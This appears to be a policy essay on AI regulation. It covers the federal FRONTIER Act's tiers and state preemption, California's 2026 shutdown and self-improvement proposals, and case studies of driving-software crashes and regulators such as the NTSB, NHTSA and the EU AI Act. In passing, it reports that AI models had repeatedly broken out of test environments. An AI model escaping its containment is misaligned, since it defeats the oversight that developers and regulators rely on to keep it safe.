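Federal politicians have argued at least as much about whether states may regulate AI as about what the rules should be. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

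The two rewrote the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It has three tiers, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tier below. The table follows the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The financial thresholds apply to affiliated companies together and cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model and report safety incidents |
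| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums, pass a yearly audit, register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Hire a licensed private verifier with access to records at any time |

This partly matches the approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended, but it keeps a compute test for the bottom tier. That tier has no revenue test, so it can cover a laboratory like the OpenAI of early 2020, which had rich backers and few customers. Today a laboratory with no sales that had spent $3 billion and trained a very large model would still have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but the safety framework and audit requirements would not apply until it earned $50 million. Revenue is a strange reason to delay those requirements, since a model can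 be dangerous before it earns anything.

The private verifiers resemble the licensed regulators that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019. According to Policy Gradients, a verifier would judge whether a very large developer's precautions are adequate and report to the company and the government at the same time every six months. An auditor in the middle tier would certify only that a developer was following its own framework. The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, so the conflict of interest that troubled Clark and Hadfield remains. To limit its effects, the bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license the verifiers and would require a yearly report to Congress on their independence.

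Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is the weakest part of the bill, because a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could defend almost any level of danger, and the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit.

The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop training, selling or internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. The developer could challenge a final order before a judge. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, so companies would know whom they were dealing with, which was not the case in the informal reviews that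 followed Trump's executive order of June 2026.

In return, the July bill barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI. The narrower wording won the support of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, according to Capitol Releases. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, said he preferred uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork". ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the limits on states and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

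Trahan released a revised version on 19 November. It makes the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed, and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, thought the revised bill "might have a shot" but called the prospects for federal legislation within a few months grim. The earlier version has been in committee since July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that 11 other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

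Under the federal floor, a developer might still face stricter rules in California, so companies lose much of the uniformity they hoped to get from a federal law. But a ceiling would have stopped the states from responding to new dangers, and they have legislated much faster than Congress.

Some legislators want to go much further. In September, a group including Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

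### California's November proposals

Newsom returned to the subject in September 2026, after AI models had repeatedly broken out of test environments. His executive order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) pointed out. The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would:

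- set baseline safety standards itself, where SB 53 lets companies write their own
- require independent testing during training and development as well as after release
- require companies to have a verified way of shutting their models down, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- have the power to cap recursive self-improvement.

Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the report. California has begun to build the inspection business that she and Clark had in mind. One recent law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety. Another, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

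None of the proposed powers exists yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The shutdown power would work only on models running on a company's own servers, not on copies people had already downloaded.

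The governor's office wrote that the baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies", but its announcement also refers to "powerful AI models". Legislators will have to decide which companies to cover, as they would have had to do with Musk's call to regulate "all orgs developing advanced AI". They will probably keep SB 53's compute threshold for the heavier duties.

### The early calls and the later laws compared

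Musk wanted regulation to cover everyone who develops advanced AI, but the laws now in force cover only the handful of companies that develop the largest general models. This narrower scope fits the race argument and answers most of the complaint about small businesses. However, legislatures have to keep adjusting a numerical threshold to cover the right companies, and a model like DeepSeek's can match larger ones while staying far below it.

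The United States has not created the regulator Musk asked for, an agency comparable to the FAA or the FDA. It has instead given the work to attorneys general, an emergency services office and a department that supervises banks. These bodies can punish a company for breaking its promises, but few of their staff can judge whether a model is safe. SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models would have been a modest version of what he wanted. The European Commission is closer, because it can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale, and its rules bind American and Chinese developers that sell in Europe. In 2020 Musk asked for a global regulator as well as national ones, but there is still no global body.

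Legislators have mostly introduced duties in his order, insight before oversight. Biden's executive order and SB 53 made developers disclose what they were doing. The proposals of 2026 would let officials set minimum standards and stop a dangerous project. Incident reports, which Brundage and colleagues recommended as a voluntary practice in 2020, are now compulsory in California and the EU. The detailed compute accounts they also recommended are not compulsory in either, even though many laws depend on a developer's own count of its FLOP. None of the laws in the table requires a developer to submit source code for certification, as Scherer proposed, or to get approval before every sale, as Tutt proposed. The power in the FRONTIER Act to suspend a model most closely resembles the FAA's power to ground an aircraft.

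Musk also wanted the rules to apply before anything went wrong. SB 53 covers a developer once it starts training a large enough model, and the EU expects developers to notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold. Neither requires developers to get permission to train. Most of SB 53's public reporting happens at release, although the largest developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. California's proposal for independent testing during training would close much of this gap, because an inspector could find a dangerous ability before anyone else had a copy of the model.

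SB 53 took effect eight and a half years after Musk told the governors that waiting for a disaster would be too late. Legislators acted before any AI system had killed large numbers of people, which is better than they did with cars or drugs. But the stronger measures, on shutdowns and self-improvement, were proposed only after models had begun escaping from their tests, and as of December 2026 they have not become law.

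## Whether car makers and other industrial firms are covered

The developer laws now in force apply to companies that train very large general models, so a company that trains only driving software falls outside them. Musk, however, named Tesla in his 2020 message. Safety officials already had some power over Tesla's software, so whether an AI law should also have covered the company depends partly on how well they were using that power.

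### What vehicle law required in 2020

American car makers certify their own vehicles, and in 2020 no federal standard covered software that steers a car. Tesla could send a new version of Autopilot to customers' cars over the internet without anyone's approval. NHTSA could order a recall only if it found a dangerous defect.

Some of the older standards hindered self-driving cars because they assumed a human driver. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that opposes early AI regulation, cites a rule requiring that drivers be able to work the brakes by foot. In January 2018 General Motors asked for an exemption for a self-driving car. NHTSA took 15 months to invite public comment, and the company withdrew the request in 2020 before receiving a decision. A company that kept the pedals and steering wheel needed no exemption, even if its software was experimental.

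European countries use type approval, under which an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. Many of the technical rules come from a United Nations body. If a driver lets go of the wheel while the car is steering, one of these rules requires the car to show a warning within 15 seconds and sound an alarm after 30. The United States had no such rule. Tesla's American cars waited 60 seconds at 25 miles an hour, and 10 seconds at 90, before the first visual warning, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). Tesla said that its European cars met the UN timings.

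So Tesla could comply with a stricter rule where one existed. But the UN rule was not very good either. At 90 miles an hour, it allowed a longer wait than Tesla's American setting did, and in most crashes a driver has less than three seconds to react. It also relied on checking the driver's hands, when it matters more whether she is watching the road.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot require them. Two fatal crashes five days apart in March 2018 led it to examine closely how companies were developing and selling driving software.

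The first was in Tempe, Arizona, where the ride-hailing company Uber was testing its experimental driving system in a Volvo. On the evening of 18 March the car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened.

The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, labelling her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time the label changed, it treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before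 braking hard, in case the alarm was false, and not to brake at full force if doing so would only make the crash less severe.

Uber was relying on the operator in the driver's seat, who was streaming a video on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no safety division, and it had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid interference between radars. When a British research centre later recreated the situation with a dummy, a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

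None of this broke a federal vehicle standard. The Volvo had met the standards when it left the factory, and no standard required automatic braking, so Uber was free to turn it off. The victim died while Uber was still developing the system, so rules that applied only from the point of sale would have come too late to protect her. This supports Musk's choice of the word "developing", even for narrow AI.

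The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every company to submit a safety report before testing such a system on public roads, and that NHTSA evaluate the reports. Reporting was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had filed a report, although 62 held permits to test in California. On 6 March, less than three weeks after Musk's message, NHTSA (2020) replied that developers did not agree on how to judge such information and that compulsory reports would not be appropriate "at this time". Disagreement over how to judge the reports is a poor reason not to collect them, though it is a fair reason not to grade them. Musk's proposal to study AI before regulating it depended on officials gathering information they did not yet know how to judge.

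Uber did more than the agency. It put a second operator back in each car, installed cameras that detect when an operator looks away, and hired experienced safety managers. It later sold its self-driving division. The NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber in April 2024, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

### The Tesla crash in Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X driving on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its highway lane into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp. It sped up and hit the damaged crash cushion of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles an hour. The driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone, died.

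The NTSB held its hearing on 25 February 2020, eight days after Musk called for regulation "including Tesla". It attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to a distracted driver who relied on it too much. It also blamed Tesla's check on drivers' attention, which measured only whether they were turning the wheel slightly.

In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a road in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had designed Autopilot for divided highways without cross traffic, but the software let drivers use it almost anywhere with lane markings. In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other car makers to restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. The other five replied, but Tesla had not formally replied after 882 days (Duffy 2020). In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in Florida in much the same way.

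Tesla told investigators that the driver decides where it is acceptable to use Autopilot. It also maintained that Autopilot was safer per mile than an average human driver. That comparison favors Autopilot because people use it mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are less common anyway. Musk's call for a regulator is also hard to reconcile with Tesla's failure to respond to the investigators, who were the closest thing to a regulator that had studied its software.

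The NTSB was almost as critical of NHTSA. It called the agency's approach "misguided, because it essentially relies on waiting for problems to occur". Musk had made the same complaint about regulators in 2019, although he named NHTSA as a model. The board thought that the 2019 crash might not have happened if NHTSA had checked car makers' safeguards after the first one. It recommended that the agency:

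- examine Autopilot for safety defects
- test automatic braking against ordinary obstacles such as road barriers
- develop standards for monitoring drivers, and then make them compulsory.

### Crash reports and investigations since 2021

NHTSA became more active in 2021. That June it issued a standing order requiring companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or self-driving systems. In August it opened a defect investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after Teslas repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars through a software update that gave drivers more warnings. NHTSA closed the investigation the following April but immediately opened another into whether the update worked. It also began investigating Tesla's more capable product, Full Self-Driving, in 2024 over crashes in poor visibility and in 2025 over traffic violations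 such as running red lights.

The recall came more than seven years after the crash in Williston. Sector oversight eventually changed the product, but it followed the slow sequence of accident, outcry and response that Musk had described.

The crash reports are the closest American equivalent, for narrow AI, to the "insight" he wanted. When the NTSB investigated two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, it found that the reports were less informative than they could be. In early 2024, Fords using the system hit stationary cars in San Antonio and Philadelphia at more than 70 miles an hour, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) notes that the data Ford's cars transmitted did not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off, so the company might not learn of a crash it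 had to report. No federal rule requires these systems to record what they were doing, and the board concluded that NHTSA's figures are probably incomplete. It asked the agency to require new cars with such systems to notify their makers automatically of reportable crashes.

Ford's BlueCruise used a camera to track the driver's eyes, which is much better than measuring pressure on the wheel. But a brief glance at the road reset the warning timer, and the camera could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise and set the car to go up to 20 miles an hour above the speed limit, according to the NTSB (2026). Six years after its Mountain View report, the board was still asking for federal standards for monitoring drivers. NHTSA had made progress on braking, with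 a new standard that covers crashes of this kind. CBT News reported that NHTSA had three open investigations into BlueCruise.

### Waymo in 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. It needs a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run them in that state, and the DMV can withdraw the permit.

On 11 November 2026, California's DMV changed Waymo's permit to keep its cars off freeways, after three of them drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 and another incident involved highway patrol cars. The DMV had already restricted the company after similar incidents in May, but the problem continued despite Waymo's corrections (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). The DMV called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California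 Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it had offered freeway rides (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, so the DMV acted before anyone was hurt. It kept Waymo's software off roads the software could not handle, which is roughly what the NTSB had been asking Tesla to do with its own software since 2017. The NTSB had understood the problem, and the difference was mainly that the DMV could order a company to act while the NTSB could only recommend it. However, the DMV's order did not become public for six days, which was a long time to leave passengers unaware of an imminent hazard.

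Waymo's overall record appears to be good. In the company's own analyses, its cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than comparable human drivers. But an average can hide poor performance in particular conditions, such as construction zones, and Waymo has had to recall its software several times.

The analyses and the freeway ban can both be right. A regulator that considered only the average would have left the cars on the freeway, but focusing on the incidents alone might have led it to ban them from city streets too, where they probably prevent injuries. The DMV used its specialist knowledge sensibly by restricting only freeway driving, and it is hard to see what a general AI agency would have added.

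### The case for including industrial firms

Supporters of including firms like Tesla can argue that coverage should depend on what a company is able to build, not on its industry. Tesla collects video from millions of cars, designs its own chips and is developing a humanoid robot. A company with those resources could move from driving software to more general AI much faster than a new firm could. If it did, an exemption for car makers would give it the same advantage over regulated rivals that an exempt firm has in the race argument.

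Exemptions also encourage companies to describe their products in ways that avoid the rules. In December 2016, for example, Uber started testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that California's rules did not apply because a person had to supervise the cars. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no such permit. The fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, happened 15 months after the San Francisco tests began.

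California still does not require a permit like Waymo's for a system that needs a driver's constant attention, even if it steers through the same junctions. The distinction is real, since a human driver can prevent an accident. But the NTSB's investigations show how unreliable that driver is, and people watch the software less closely as it improves.

These are good arguments against exempting an industry, but weaker ones for covering everything a company in that industry does. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed spending trigger would cover a car maker once it spent enough on general AI, even if it relabelled itself as a robot maker or a bank.

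### The case against including them

Industrial firms would object first to answering to two regulators. Suppose NHTSA finds that a driving system fails to detect cyclists at dusk, and the maker has a fix ready within a week. An AI agency that required a 30-day review of every new version would keep the dangerous version on the road for another month. Congress could write an exception for urgent fixes, but the two agencies would then have to agree on what counts as urgent.

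ICLE argues more broadly that existing rules on fraud, discrimination and product safety already deal with most harm from AI, and that regulators should wait for evidence before adding more. Its model is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, which largely kept the FAA from regulating passenger safety until 2023 unless there was a serious accident. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent. ICLE credits the law with helping a new industry grow.

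That arrangement is reasonable for people who choose to board a rocket. The woman in Tempe had not agreed to take part in a test, and neither had the drivers of the stationary cars that the Fords hit. Even the spaceflight law let the FAA protect the public on the ground. Waiting for evidence on public roads puts other people at risk, so regulators who wait should at least require the safety reports that NHTSA declined to require.

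Specialist regulators usually know more about the hazards of their industry. The NTSB knew from aircraft accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship that people are poor at supervising a machine that rarely fails. A new AI agency would have had to learn this. But NHTSA, which had the legal power to act, had access to the same research and did little with it for years. The American record therefore favors strengthening the vehicle regulator over leaving things as they were in 2020.

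Musk himself had supplied another objection in 2018, when he distinguished driving software from the AI he feared.

 

Driving software can kill people, but the harm from each crash is local, the maker can change the software overnight, and nobody expects it to escape its owner's control. If an AI agency with a few dozen engineers had spent its time on details such as how cars detect lane markings, it would have done little about general AI. A vehicle regulator with real powers is the better choice for narrow driving software. A car maker would need to contact the AI agency only when the company's AI work became more general.

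### Vehicles under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes close to this division. It treats AI that performs a safety function in a car as high-risk, but most of its high-risk duties do not apply to cars directly. Instead, the Act amends the laws on type approval, as its full title shows (printed in Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*). When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules on such AI, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on training data, record-keeping and human oversight.

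A car maker therefore deals with one approval system for its driving software. But the requirements affect the company only when the Commission turns them into vehicle rules, and "take into account" leaves the Commission some freedom to weaken them.

The Act's duties on general-purpose models also apply to car makers. If a car maker trained a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sold it in Europe as a voice assistant, the Commission would supervise the model, which would be above the threshold for systemic risk. The vehicle authorities would still approve the car's steering.

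In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the duties on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Siemens and Germany's machine builders pressed for the treatment car makers already had, with AI in machinery covered by machinery law and no separate set of duties. The 2026 amendment gave makers of regulated products until August 2028 to meet the high-risk duties, but it did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The delay matters less to car makers than to firms whose products the Act regulates directly.

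### Tesla under five sets of rules

Tesla had revenue of about $24.6 billion in 2019 and spent $1.3 billion on all research and development, including work on batteries and car bodies. In 2025 its revenue was about $95 billion and its research spending about $6.4 billion. Tesla does not publish the training compute of its driving models or say how much of its research budget goes to AI. The table shows how five sets of rules would apply to the company, including some that did not exist in 2020.

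| Rules | Tesla in 2020 | Tesla in 2026 | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer's draft | Existing Autopilot exempt, new systems certified or strictly liable | Driving software and robots certified or strictly liable | When an update would count as a new system |
| White Paper | Driving software high-risk | Driving software high-risk, robots perhaps | Which sectors the law would have listed |
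| EU AI Act | Driving software under type approval | The same, plus model duties if Tesla sells a general model | Whether any Tesla model is general enough |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Covered only if it trains a general model above 10^26 FLOP | Training compute and generality |
| $1 billion spending trigger | Not covered | Covered only if it spends that much on general AI | Spending on general AI |

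Under Scherer's draft, Tesla's liability would depend largely on whether it applied for a certificate. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash in 2019. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. If Scherer's rules had applied and the software had been uncertified, the victims could have collected the whole $129 million from Tesla, which would then have had to pursue the driver for his share. The extra $86 million would be a real incentive to seek certification, but a company of Tesla's size could pay it and carry on without a certificate.

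The White Paper would have covered Tesla's driving software in both years, because transport is a risky sector and steering is a risky use. It is less certain that it would have covered the humanoid robot, which could injure someone in a factory, because the Commission's example sectors did not include manufacturing.

Under the EU AI Act, Tesla could offer a general-purpose model in its cars without being that model's developer. It already sells cars with Grok, a chatbot from Musk's AI company xAI. The Act's duties for model developers fall on xAI unless Tesla changes Grok substantially. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for a substantial change at about a third of the compute used to train the original model. If training Grok took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Tesla would have to use more than about 10^26 FLOP on its own changes.

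Tesla probably has enough computers to cross SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. By the end of 2024 it had a cluster of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If Tesla used the whole cluster to train one model, and each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the cluster would perform 2 × 10^19 per second and reach the threshold in about 58 days. But a model that only drives would not count, because SB 53 applies to models designed for a wide range of tasks. It is less clear whether a model that controlled both cars and household robots would count.

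The spending trigger also depends on whether the AI is general. Tesla would have to spend about 16% of its 2025 research budget on general AI to reach $1 billion. In 2020 it would have needed about three quarters of its 2019 budget, which is implausible for a company that was also developing cars and batteries. Spending on the robot could now take Tesla past the threshold, because the trigger also counts work whose general aim is merely foreseeable. Musk's promises about what the robot will do could be used as evidence against an exemption.

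SB 53 combines the revenue of companies under common control, which complicates the calculation for Musk's companies. He runs both Tesla and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, but sharing a chief executive does not make them one company. Musk owns only a minority of Tesla's shares, although a Delaware judge held in January 2024 that he had controlled Tesla for the purposes of his pay deal. Another court applying a different law might not reach the same view.

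Whether Tesla and xAI are under common control would hardly matter for SB 53. The law combines affiliates' revenue but not their training compute, so xAI's models would not make Tesla a frontier developer, and SpaceX earns far more than the $500 million threshold without Tesla. Common control could matter a great deal under the spending trigger, because xAI spends well over $1 billion a year. If a court treated the companies as one, Tesla could be covered even if its own engineers worked only on driving. Tesla's purchase of about $2 billion of xAI shares in 2026 should not count as Tesla's research spending, unless the companies used it to move research from one to the other.

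Today's developer laws therefore cover SpaceX more clearly than any other Musk company. In 2020 SpaceX made rockets, and a law that exempted industrial firms by name might well have exempted it.

### A manufacturer that buys its AI

By contrast, a pump manufacturer that buys a chatbot for its customers and a program to screen job applicants develops no AI, so Musk's wording, SB 53 and the spending trigger would not cover it, however large it was. Scherer's draft could make it liable as an operator if the software was uncertified. The White Paper would have treated the screening program as high-risk, and from December 2027 the EU Act will require the manufacturer to supervise the program's use. The chatbot brings only light duties, such as making sure customers know they are talking to a machine.
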